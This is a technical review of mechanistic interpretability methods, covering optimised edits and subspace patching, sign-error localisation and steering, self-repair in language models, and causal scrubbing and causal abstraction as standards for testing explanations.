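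### Whether an optimised edit is too powerful to be a test

Editing the random heads might have worked mainly because of the training. An optimiser with enough freedom can build a new way of producing truthful answers almost anywhere in the model, whether or not one already existed there.

The equation partly supports this objection. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, it restricts b, but not a, to the chosen heads. An edit at a single head enters the residual stream only through that head, but its strength can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, including any that carry information about truth. For such an edit, a has 4,096 trained numbers and b has 128. Restricting a to the same head would leave 256 numbers in total and make a fairer test of what one head can do.

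Even so, the objection does not restore the original evidence for localisation. If an edit is powerful enough to work almost anywhere, its success at the chosen heads shows little about them. Bayes' rule makes this more precise:

odds after a success = odds before × P(success if the model relies on these heads) / P(success if it doesn't)

A successful edit multiplies the odds that the model relies on the edited heads by the ratio of the success rate at heads it relies on to the success rate at heads it doesn't. For sets of 16 heads, optimised edits often succeed at random heads, so the ratio is not far above 1. For single heads, 5 of 24 edits succeeded. If the model relies on none of those 24 heads, the ratio could be as high as 24/5, or 4.8. A successful edit at one head would then be some evidence that the model relies on it, but much weaker evidence than it would seem without the random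 control.

The original method is weaker but shows a much larger difference between chosen and random heads. However, that comparison changes both where the vector is added and how good the vector is. Li and colleagues also note that their method adds one constant vector to the residual stream in each layer. Later layers receive only the total, so they would respond the same way if the same vector had come from somewhere else. An investigator could therefore make a better comparison by taking the total vector that the chosen heads add in a layer, finding the closest match that random heads in that layer can produce, and scaling it to the same length. If the random heads then worked as well as the chosen ones, their poor vectors would explain the earlier difference.

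Wang and Veitch slightly overstate their results when they say that truthfulness does not appear to be localisable. Their edits at random heads remove a reason to believe that the chosen heads are special, but the unedited model may still make special use of them. Ablation would be more informative. An investigator could remove the 16 chosen heads' contribution on questions the model already answers truthfully, and check whether the model then gives more false answers than it does after removing random heads with equally large outputs.

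### The advantage on multiple-choice questions

After optimised edits, the chosen heads kept one small advantage over random heads, in multiple-choice scores. Researchers score this test by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed list of answers, rather than having it write its own. They count a question as correct if a true answer has the highest probability.

Wang and Veitch suggest that the chosen heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, though they don't consider this rigorous evidence either. These can differ because a model may give a true answer a higher probability than the false ones on a multiple-choice list, but give all of them such low probabilities that it would write something else. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, steering raised the share of truthful written answers from 31.6% to 49.1% but raised multiple-choice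 accuracy only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

A less interesting explanation is that the researchers chose the heads using the same kind of material as the test. The probes learned to separate the listed true and false answers in TruthfulQA, and the multiple-choice test measures the probabilities the model gives to listed answers from the same dataset. Heads that respond to differences between those texts could help with the test without having any wider connection to truth. Comparing chosen and random heads on multiple-choice questions from another dataset would help settle this. Li and colleagues tested their chosen heads on three other datasets and found improvements of 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points, but did not compare them with random heads.

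Other researchers have directly compared probe accuracy with the success of steering. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports attempts to steer models to acknowledge cues in their prompts. Across four cues, the effect of steering had no relationship with probe performance in any of the models, though four cues could reveal only a strong relationship. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) examines speech models layer by layer. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004 in one case and 0.64 in another. Probes can therefore sometimes help people choose where to steer, but people need to check this for each model and task.

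### Patching a direction that is normally inactive

Two years before Wang and Veitch's work, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed one way an optimised intervention can mislead. The paper studied subspace patching, which copies only the part of a component's activation that lies along certain directions, whereas ordinary activation patching copies the whole activation. Researchers often find these directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains them so that the patch changes the output as much as possible in the desired way.

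Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network to explain the problem. It receives a number x, sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs the third unit plus twice the second. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third unit, because the first has no effect on the output and the second would have an effect but is always zero.

Suppose an investigator patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, also changes the output to 5, because the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1. Since the first unit differs between the runs, patching along the diagonal activates the second unit, which the network does not normally use.

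Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model that can usually tell who receives something in a sentence. If Mary and John go shopping and the sentence ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name was introduced first or second, and that later heads use this to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little. The researchers trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer, and tested both on new names and sentences. Each patch came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch would make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary".

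| What they patched | Average fall in preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

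A fall of 100% means that the model no longer prefers either name. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least three-quarters of the independent directions in its activations can't affect the model's output. If a trained direction carries information that the model uses, removing its inactive part should not matter. Doing so removed most of the MLP direction's effect but hardly changed the residual stream direction's effect.

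When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction in it with a stronger effect than the original one, even though a random MLP has learned nothing about names. As with the randomly chosen attention heads, an optimised intervention worked in a part of the model that had no particular connection to the task.

Makelov and colleagues also showed that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does approximately the same thing as changing an MLP's activations along one direction. When they removed the part of that direction that could not affect the output, the edits almost completely stopped working. A ROME edit could therefore work by activating a normally inactive pathway, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found that editing succeeded regardless of where they had located the fact.

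### Whether this is an illusion

Several of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say that these directions are real facts about the network and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next part of the network ignores, so a good description of what a model represents may include such directions.

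Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the same tiny network. Even the direction of the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues consider the right one, has a part that does not affect the output, because a rise in the third unit can cancel a fall in the second. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, the patch raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so that direction also failed the test.

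Their figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the definition of a subspace patch requires, gives an output of 5 again. But the test still fails in the tiny network, because the misleading direction then also gives 5. Only one direction in that network affects the output, and removing everything else leaves that same direction in both cases. In GPT-2, many directions affect the output, and the test did distinguish between the MLP and the residual stream.

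Wu and colleagues also object to the measure of success. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, and they take this to mean that DAS correctly found nothing important there. They point out that a 50% fall in preference can be trivial, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 usually has a much stronger preference, with odds of about 33 to 1 on an average sentence. A 46.7% fall in preference would reduce these odds to about 6 to 1. The model would still choose the right name, but the change is considerable, and Makelov and colleagues argue that three such components could together change the answer.

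The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction might only insert the other fact's answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work on facts outside the pair, a weakness the experiment with names did not have.

The two groups agree on much of what happens inside GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, patching a trained direction changed the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The two groups still disagree, mostly about what to call a direction that can influence the answer but that the model does not seem to use. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no general definition of the true explanation. They say the MLP might contain two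 active directions whose effects normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to be true of every MLP that has a seemingly unused direction of this kind.

### Later tests of optimised patches

In the table above, both trained directions have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how this can happen in *Whose Effect Is It?*. For small changes, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the output in the opposite direction. If this approximation holds for GPT-2's MLP, the rest of its activation would shift the output in the opposite direction by about 55 percentage points.

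Common DAS training objectives keep rewarding larger effects, so they favour directions of this kind. In one small model, patching a single trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect the network itself produces.

This suggests a way to make optimised edits less powerful, though it does not directly fix the experiment on truthfulness. The IPO objective also has a target, but the researchers set it through τ instead of measuring it in the unedited model. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes another precaution, which is to choose directions without considering the size of their effect. Its experiments also follow Makelov and colleagues' advice to patch the residual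 stream.

It is still uncertain how often optimised patches use inactive pathways in ordinary models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models and could switch them off to see which patches depended on them. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", 81–100% of successful patches along directions trained with DAS got most of their effect from the planted pathways. These figures exclude the best-hidden type of pathway, in which every neuron stays within its normal range.

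In unmodified versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons being outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when the researchers barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real information. Their detector was unreliable for the best-hidden pathways, so the low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia do not rule them out.

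## Sign errors and outdated values: when changing the located parts does not change the error

An edit can succeed in a part of the model that has no special connection to the behaviour, as edits to randomly chosen attention heads did for truthfulness. Investigators also run into the reverse problem, where they find and change components that contribute to an error, but the error remains. Two studies from 2026 give enough detail to work out why. One is about wrong plus and minus signs in mathematics, and the other about models that answer with a value the user has since replaced.

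### One wrong sign in a long calculation

Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, tested versions of Gemma, Mistral, Phi, Llama and Qwen with 14 to 72 billion weights. One task was to find the determinant of a 4×4 grid of numbers. The usual method multiplies each entry in the top row by the determinant of a smaller grid, and alternately adds and subtracts the results. The other task was integration by parts, whose formula

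∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du

introduces a new minus sign each time the model applies it.

Qwen calculated one determinant as 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323. It had written a minus before the third product, where the rule requires a plus, so that product contributed +120 instead of −120. Every other step was right, and the correct answer is 83.

The researchers kept only errors like this one, in which the number was right and the sign alone was wrong. They used 504 errors and 496 correct solutions to choose which components to test, and held out another 1,024 errors and 1,229 correct solutions for the tests themselves. For each solution, they gave the model its own text up to the token before the sign and measured

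lead = logit of the sign the model wrote − logit of the other sign

A lead of 2 corresponds to odds of e², or about 7 to 1.

To see where the lead arises, they multiplied the residual stream after each layer by the model's final matrix, as if the model had to answer at that point. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70–100% of the errors with a final lead of at least 2, depending on the model and task. It mostly peaked just as late for correct signs, so a late peak is typical of how these models write signs, whether right or wrong.

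### Direct logit attribution

The researchers then ranked components by direct logit attribution. This method multiplies each component's output by part of the final matrix to find how much the component adds directly to the lead:

direct contribution = o · (w₁ − w₂)

Here o is the component's output at that token, after the model's final rescaling, and w₁ and w₂ are the columns of the final matrix for the written sign and the other sign. The contributions of the embedding and all the components add up to the lead.

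The highest-ranked MLPs were near the end of each network, such as layers 77 and 79 of Llama's 80 (numbered from 0). Their effects differed between models. Qwen's layer 75 raises the score of the minus sign whether the model is writing a plus or a minus, while Llama's layer 79 increases the lead of whichever sign the model is about to write. Agarwal and colleagues call the first kind a stamp and the second an amplifier.

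The method misses effects that pass through later layers. If a head adds nothing to either sign's score but makes a later MLP add 2 to the score of minus, the method attributes 2 to the MLP and 0 to the head. Something like this happened in Gemma. The late heads directly contributed almost exactly zero, but on held-out integration errors, ablating one of them lowered the lead by 0.45 and ablating another raised it by 0.51.

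The method can also give a component too much credit. In Phi, one head in layer 36 contributed 2.89 logits to the lead on determinant errors, more than any MLP. Ablating it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the ablation. A repeat on the same text should give almost the same number, so something in the procedure probably changed, but both results are far below 2.89. Because the scores are a sum, removing the head must lower the lead by the full 2.89 unless something after the head compensates.

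### Removing single heads, single layers and groups of layers

Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested the components by ablation, removing one attention head at a time, then one MLP layer at a time, and finally up to five MLP layers together. For comparison, they removed 40 random sets of five layers. The table gives the average change in the lead on held-out determinant errors, except for Phi's strongest head, where the average comes from the errors used to choose components.

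| Model | Strongest head | Strongest layer | Chosen layers together | Random layers together | Signs switched, chosen layers | Signs switched, random layers (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 | 22 of 126 | 5.5 |
| Llama | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 | 41 of 192 | 11.5 |
| Mistral | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 | 11 of 142 | 4.0 |
| Phi | −0.46 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 | 2 of 150 | 3.4 |
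| Qwen | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 | 24 of 147 | 2.1 |

Removing a single head never switched a sign. Removing the chosen layers together switched 100 of the 757 signs (13%), about four times as many as removing random layers, but most of the errors remained. On integration by parts, removing the chosen layers switched only 12 of 267 signs.

Llama's integration errors show that a component can contribute to an error even when removing it doesn't correct the error. Removing five layers cut the wrong sign's average lead from 14.61 to 7.52, a much larger drop than any of the random sets produced. But a lead of 7.52 still means odds of more than 1,800 to 1 for the wrong sign, and only 1 of the 21 signs switched.

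The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. Removing Llama's layer 79 lowered the lead by 1.79 in this experiment but by 0.91 in another that the paper describes the same way and that used nearly the same errors.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried patching, replacing a layer's activation in a wrong solution with the average activation from correct solutions. This fixed almost none of the wrong solutions. They had predicted this because, in models like Qwen, the chosen layers do much the same thing in correct and incorrect solutions.

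This suggests that the researchers found where the models write a sign but not why it is sometimes the wrong one. They argue that an earlier mistake would have been visible in the middle layers, where the lead is usually close to zero or negative. However, their measurement detects only information that already affects the two signs' scores. An earlier layer could lose the model's position in the row without yet changing either score.

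### Steering away from the minus sign

Two-thirds of the errors were minus signs that should have been plus signs, so the researchers tried to steer the models away from minus. They took the difference between the final matrix's columns for minus and plus, rescaled it to length 1, and called this the sign direction, d. At two of the late layers, they replaced the output o with

o − α(o · d)d

Setting α = 1 removes everything the layer adds along the sign direction, and setting α = 3 also adds twice that amount in the opposite direction. The table shows the results with α = 3 for held-out errors in which the model wrote a minus sign.

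| Model | Determinants: signs switched | Average change in lead | Integration: signs switched | Average change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 17 of 41 (41%) | −5.37 | 15 of 28 (54%) | −3.96 |
| Llama | 42 of 121 (35%) | −4.52 | 13 of 14 (93%) | −20.72 |
| Mistral | 39 of 114 (34%) | −1.00 | 39 of 56 (70%) | −6.05 |
| Phi | 5 of 122 (4%) | −8.96 | 3 of 68 (4%) | −15.11 |
| Qwen | 6 of 25 (24%) | −8.14 | 10 of 25 (40%) | −7.20 |

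Most of the switches corrected the sign, though 9 of Llama's 42 switches on determinants changed a right sign to a wrong one. A random vector of the same size switched 1 of 923 signs in the whole experiment.

Phi is the researchers' main evidence that locating an error does not mean steering can correct it. The wrong answer's lead peaked in the last quarter of Phi's layers in 97% of determinant errors and all integration errors, yet steering switched almost none of the answers, as the researchers had predicted before scoring the held-out errors. Their figures show that steering lowered the lead on determinants more in Phi than in any other model, although they describe Phi as immune to the intervention. Few answers switched because the wrong sign started much further ahead in Phi, with a median lead of 17.8, or odds of about 50 million to 1. Lowering that lead by 9 still leaves odds of several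 thousand to 1 in favour of the wrong sign.

It is also doubtful that Phi is the best-localised model. A late peak shows that the lead builds up late, but many components could still produce it. In Phi about 15 layers write the sign, and removing random layers lowered the lead more than removing the chosen ones did. The study therefore shows that the depth of the peak doesn't predict whether steering will work, but it doesn't show that a behaviour confined to a few components can resist changes to them.

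Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the type of layer is a better guide, with stamps easier to steer than amplifiers. Their results don't support this either. Llama has the clearest amplifier and switched most often on integration by parts, while Qwen has the clearest stamp and switched less often than every model except Phi.

Even where steering worked, it made the model less likely to write a minus sign whether or not a minus was correct. In Llama, it also turned 131 of 138 correct minus signs on determinants into plus signs, while leaving all 72 correct plus signs unchanged. This is expected because the sign direction comes from the final matrix, so subtracting it near the end of the network directly lowers the score of minus, whatever raised that score in the first place.

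The researchers also steered at layers in the middle of the networks and found almost no effect. But the size of the change depends on how much a layer already adds along the sign direction, and these layers add little. A stronger control would add a vector of the same length along the sign direction at late layers outside the chosen set. If that switched as many signs, successful steering would be weak evidence about which layers cause the errors.

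### Answering with a value that has changed

In the second study, the information the model needs is still in its context. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models conversations in which a user changes a preference and then asks for the current one. In one example, a user prefers a visual learning style, later switches to reading, and then mentions that visual was an earlier choice, no longer current. Asked for the current preference, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual".

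The models seem to retain the current value. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, a probe on its last layer still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8%, compared with at most 6.4% after the researchers shuffled the labels. The model's attention heads also gave old values a share of their attention that was 19.4 percentage points larger in these errors than in correct answers. Both results are correlational.

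To find out which heads matter, Guo, Fang and colleagues turned to Pythia-160M, a model small enough for them to test each of its 144 heads. They paired prompts on which it gave an old value with similar prompts that it answered correctly, and copied heads' outputs from the successful run into the failed one. They measured the gap between the scores of the current value and the old value, and calculated

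recovery = (gap with some heads replaced − original gap) / (gap with all heads replaced − original gap)

Replacing 12 heads, chosen on 43 pairs, gave a recovery of 0.81 on 53 other pairs, compared with 0.36 for the best single head. The 12 heads seem to largely control which value the model gives.

Removing heads gave a more mixed result. Removing the heads that favour old values corrected 38% of 73 old-value errors, compared with an average of 9% for random sets of heads in the same layers. But removing the heads that favour the current value changed only 4% of 81 correct answers to an old value, compared with 3% for random sets.

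These results can all be true because replacing a head and removing it are different changes, made here to different runs. The example's figures are invented. Each is an amount added to the gap, and the model gives the current value if the total is positive.

| Invented data | Chosen heads | Everything else | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful run | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| Failed run | −1 | 0 | −1 |
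| Failed run, chosen heads replaced | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Successful run, chosen heads removed | 0 | +1 | +1 |

If replacing all the heads would raise the gap from −1 to +4, replacing the chosen ones gives a recovery of 0.8 (4/5). But removing the same heads from the successful run leaves the current value ahead by 1, so the answer does not change. The results differ because replacement removes a harmful contribution and adds a helpful one, while removal only takes away the helpful one.

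Measurements of the most important head fit this account. In correct answers, 75% of its attention went to the current value. In old-value errors, only 40% did, and the other 60% went to the old values. The head carried much the same information in both cases, but in different proportions. The researchers may also have removed different heads from the 12 they replaced, since they seem to have used a different criterion to choose them. Reporting how far the gap fell after each removal, as well as how many answers changed, would show whether the heads favouring the current value had contributed to the gap.

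### Choosing heads by their attention, and repairing them too early

Guo, Fang and colleagues also tried to correct errors in larger models by making selected heads attend more to the current value and less to old ones. For five models, they used gradients to find heads whose attention affected the answer, then tried different numbers of these heads on separate conversations. They adjusted the strength of the change for each prompt. This corrected 84–95% of the errors in which a model gave an old value and preserved at least 98% of answers that were already right.

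In Qwen2.5-14B, they instead chose eight heads that favoured old values more strongly when the model was wrong. Applying a fixed change to these heads' attention corrected only 13 of 491 errors. The heads seem to have been correlated with the errors without causing them, but the two methods also differed in the number of heads and the strength of the change, so the choice of heads may not be the main reason for the poor result. Both methods needed a program to identify the current value in the conversation first, so neither is a general remedy.

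A repair can also fail because later text undoes it. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position. In Pythia-160M, the researchers took a key from a successful run and substituted it at the position where the user updated the value. This corrected 93% of errors when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation came first, including a later mention of the old value. Someone who tested only the longer version might conclude that the key has little to do with the error.

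### Redundancy

A behaviour is redundant if several components contribute to it and the model can still produce it when any one of them is removed, even if the others stay the same. Removing one component should then have a small effect, and removing them together should have roughly the sum of their individual effects.

Llama's integration errors fit this prediction. Removing its two strongest layers separately lowered the lead by 3.46 and 2.62, a total of 6.08, and removing all five layers together lowered it by 7.09. Phi's results are harder to explain this way. Removing up to 15 of its highest-ranked layers lowered the lead by only 1.34 on determinants and raised it by 2.23 on integration by parts.

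In Pythia-160M, an investigator could remove increasingly large groups of the heads that favour the current value and record the gap each time. If the model is redundant, the gap should shrink steadily while the answers stay right, and the answers should start to change once the gap reaches zero.

### Later layers that compensate

Other components may also change what they do when one is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model with 7 billion weights completing factual statements. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer with the drop in that score when they ablated the layer. The drop was smaller than the direct contribution in most layers and on most prompts, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation also disturbs later layers.

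To find out why, they ablated one layer and remeasured the direct contributions of all later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before, which partly made up for the loss. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less after the ablation. The model had not learned to compensate by being trained with parts missing, since its training did not use dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network.

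Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation in several families of models when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. Part of it came from the rescaling before the final matrix, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so removing a large output can increase the effect of everything that remains.

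Compensation is the most likely explanation for the head in Phi whose direct contribution was 2.89 but whose removal caused a drop of 0.46 or none. Qwen's determinant errors also show a hint of it. Removing the strongest layer lowered the lead by 0.46 and removing the next strongest lowered it by 0.42, so removing five layers that acted independently could have lowered it by at most 0.46 + 4 × 0.42 = 2.14. Removing all five together lowered it by 2.52. The excess is small, and the uncertainty about the sizes of these effects applies here too.

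Agarwal and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues when explaining their results, but they do not report measuring the later layers again after an ablation. That would be the most direct test, and they had the tools to run it. Another test is to ablate a component while holding all later components at their original outputs. If the heads favouring the current value in Pythia-160M matter but later layers compensate for their loss, ablating them this way should change many more answers.

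### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can also produce activations that later layers never receive on ordinary text. The result may then reflect how the model responds to unusual activations more than what caused the error, which could hide a real effect or create a false one.

Steering with α = 3 may well do this, because it reverses the component of a layer's output along the sign direction and doubles its size. When models continued writing after strong steering, their solutions often ended without a readable final answer. The random vectors rarely switched a sign, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the switches. But this doesn't show that the steered activations were normal, because a random vector has almost no direct effect on the scores of plus and minus.

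An investigator could record how much each late layer adds along the sign direction in thousands of ordinary solutions, then check whether the steered values fall within that range. They could also steer with real outputs from solutions in which the same layer pushed strongly towards plus. If these switched far fewer signs than the artificial values did, the unusual size of the steering would account for some of its apparent success, but if they switched as many, the size would not matter.

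The same check applies to Pythia-160M. The model does produce the outputs copied from a successful run, although they may not normally occur alongside the rest of the failed run. Removing a head may give later layers a less natural input, and the random sets show that this alone can change answers. Instead of removing the heads that favour the current value, one could replace their outputs with those from unrelated conversations, as McGrath and colleagues did when they ablated each layer with outputs from 15 other prompts. If many more correct answers then changed to old values, the original test would have understated how much the model depends on those heads.

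## Proposed standards for testing an explanation of a model's internals

Copying activations from other inputs can also test a complete explanation, one that states what each part of a network computes and how the parts fit together. An informal explanation, such as "these heads process truthfulness", is hard to refute because it doesn't specify what should happen when someone changes the heads. Several researchers have proposed ways to make explanations precise enough to refute.

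To illustrate the main methods, suppose a small network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and has three neurons, P, Q and R, between its inputs and its output. Somebody proposes that P holds x + y, Q holds z, R does nothing useful, and the output is P + Q. The network gets every sum right, but so would a network in which P holds x and Q holds y + z, so ordinary test questions can't distinguish the two.

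### Causal scrubbing

An AI safety organisation published a test for such hypotheses in 2022. The idea in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is that a hypothesis implies which activations an investigator can swap without changing the network's behaviour. For the input [1, 3, 5], whose sum is 9, the investigator would make these swaps:

1. Replace P's activation with its value on another input whose first two numbers add up to 4, such as [2, 2, 9].
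2. Replace Q's activation with its value on another input whose third number is 5, such as [7, 0, 5].
3. Replace R's activation with its value on any input at all.

If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 4 + 5 = 9. In the rival network, P would contribute 2 and Q would contribute 0 + 5, so the output would be 7 and the hypothesis would fail.

The method then works backwards through the network. According to the hypothesis, P ignores the third number, so the investigator also gives P a random third number. The investigator makes all the permitted swaps at once, chooses them at random, and repeats this for many inputs. The result is a single score based on the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are:

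performance recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after swaps) / (loss with shuffled labels − normal loss)

A score of 100% means that the swaps did not worsen the network's performance, and 0% means that the network did as badly as it would if the right answers were shuffled.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers believed that two attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that a third head checks that no bracket closes before its partner has opened.

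| What the hypothesis covers | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Which three heads matter and what each one checks | 93% |
| The same, and how the first two heads get their information | 88% |
| The same as the first row, and how the third head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these | 72% |

The score fell as the hypothesis became more detailed, because added detail permits more swaps. Under the most detailed hypothesis, a single output could combine activations from up to 51 inputs. The researchers concluded that their account was roughly right but wrong or incomplete in several details.

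They also tested a popular account of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier in a text and "Mary" has just appeared again, these heads make "Smith" more likely. This simple account recovered only 35% of the performance of a two-layer model. When they let information travel by more routes, for instance by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, the score rose to 86%.

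That increase comes partly from how the score works. Each extra route rules out some swaps, and a hypothesis that ruled out every swap would always score 100% while explaining nothing. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses that are about equally specific. The researchers also acknowledge that it is inconsistent to require exact matches for each swap while accepting hypotheses that score below 100%.

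### Why the replacement should come from a real input

Redwood Research prefers to replace a part's activations with those from other inputs rather than with zeros, because calling a part unimportant usually means that it carries no relevant information, not that the network would work without it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found neurons that show the difference between these two claims.

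In this experiment Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But the preference hardly changed when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relies on, not information about a particular city. Someone who had run only the random control could easily have concluded that these neurons store facts about capitals.

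### Causal abstraction

In causal scrubbing, the investigator makes swaps that should not affect the answer, whereas Geiger, Wu and colleagues make swaps that should change it and check that it changes by the right amount. *Faithful, interpretable model explanations via causal abstraction*, a 2022 Stanford AI Lab blog post, explains their method and is the source of the addition example.

A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a quantity in the simple model has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. An interchange intervention tests this. Suppose the simple model sums [x, y, z] by adding x and y, then adding z, and a part of the network, P, is thought to represent x + y. For the input [4, 5, 6], x + y is 9. Using this 9 in place of 4 in the simple model's calculation for [1, 3, 5] gives 9 + 5 = 14. The investigator then copies P's activation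 from the network's run on [4, 5, 6] into its run on [1, 3, 5] and checks whether the output is also 14.

| | Ordinary output for [1, 3, 5] | After scrubbing | After the interchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the hypothesis | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Network where P holds x + y and Q holds z | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Network where P holds x and Q holds y + z | 9 | 7 | 12 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the prediction. The rival network's output matches only when the two inputs have the same second number. If every number is a random digit from 0 to 9, the rival network's accuracy on swaps of P is 10%, although it adds perfectly.

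The results of both tests depend on which inputs are used. If the second number were 3 in every test input, the rival network would pass both, because two inputs with the same x would always have the same x + y. Redwood Research lists this among the limitations of scrubbing. Another limitation is that scrubbing can make an incomplete hypothesis look better than it is. Some networks have a part that suppresses a rule of thumb where the rule doesn't apply. If a hypothesis leaves out that part, the swaps disrupt the suppression, and the network may do better than it should on inputs where the rule does apply.

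### Hypotheses that match any network

A network may not store x + y in one neuron, so investigators often look for it in a combination of neurons. They convert the activations into new coordinates with a function called an alignment map, make the swap there, and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search, the method used to find the disputed directions in GPT-2, finds an alignment map by training but is limited to linear ones.

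In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without that restriction, and under fairly weak conditions, for any network and any algorithm, some map will match the two. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complex map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the answer that the hypothesis predicts, and set the activations to produce that answer. Because the map itself computes the answer, the match reveals nothing about the network.

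They also found such maps in practice. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with language models whose weights were still random, on a task in which the model completes "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the other person's name. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. This resembles Wang and Veitch's result with randomly chosen attention heads, where a powerful enough search succeeded almost anywhere.

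Sutter and colleagues observed that the maps could be simpler after more training, so a map's complexity may contain information about the network. But they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. A high accuracy is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers state which maps they searched and how well the same search does on an untrained network.

### When several explanations pass

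Even with simple maps, more than one explanation can pass. A third addition network could have three neurons that hold x, y and z separately, and an output that adds all three at once. An investigator who thinks the network adds x and y first could treat the x and y neurons together as the place that holds x + y. Copying their values from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as predicted. Another investigator, who thinks the network adds y and z first, could copy the y and z neurons instead and get 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, also as predicted. Both hypotheses would score 100%, although the network never calculates x + y or y + z separately.

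In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how often more than one explanation meets a given standard. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that does. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", so it makes sense to ask which method it uses.

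The researchers first tested every part of the network that might compute XOR by itself, and found 85 such circuits that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they counted the ways to assign logical operations, such as AND and OR, to its neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total. They then took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

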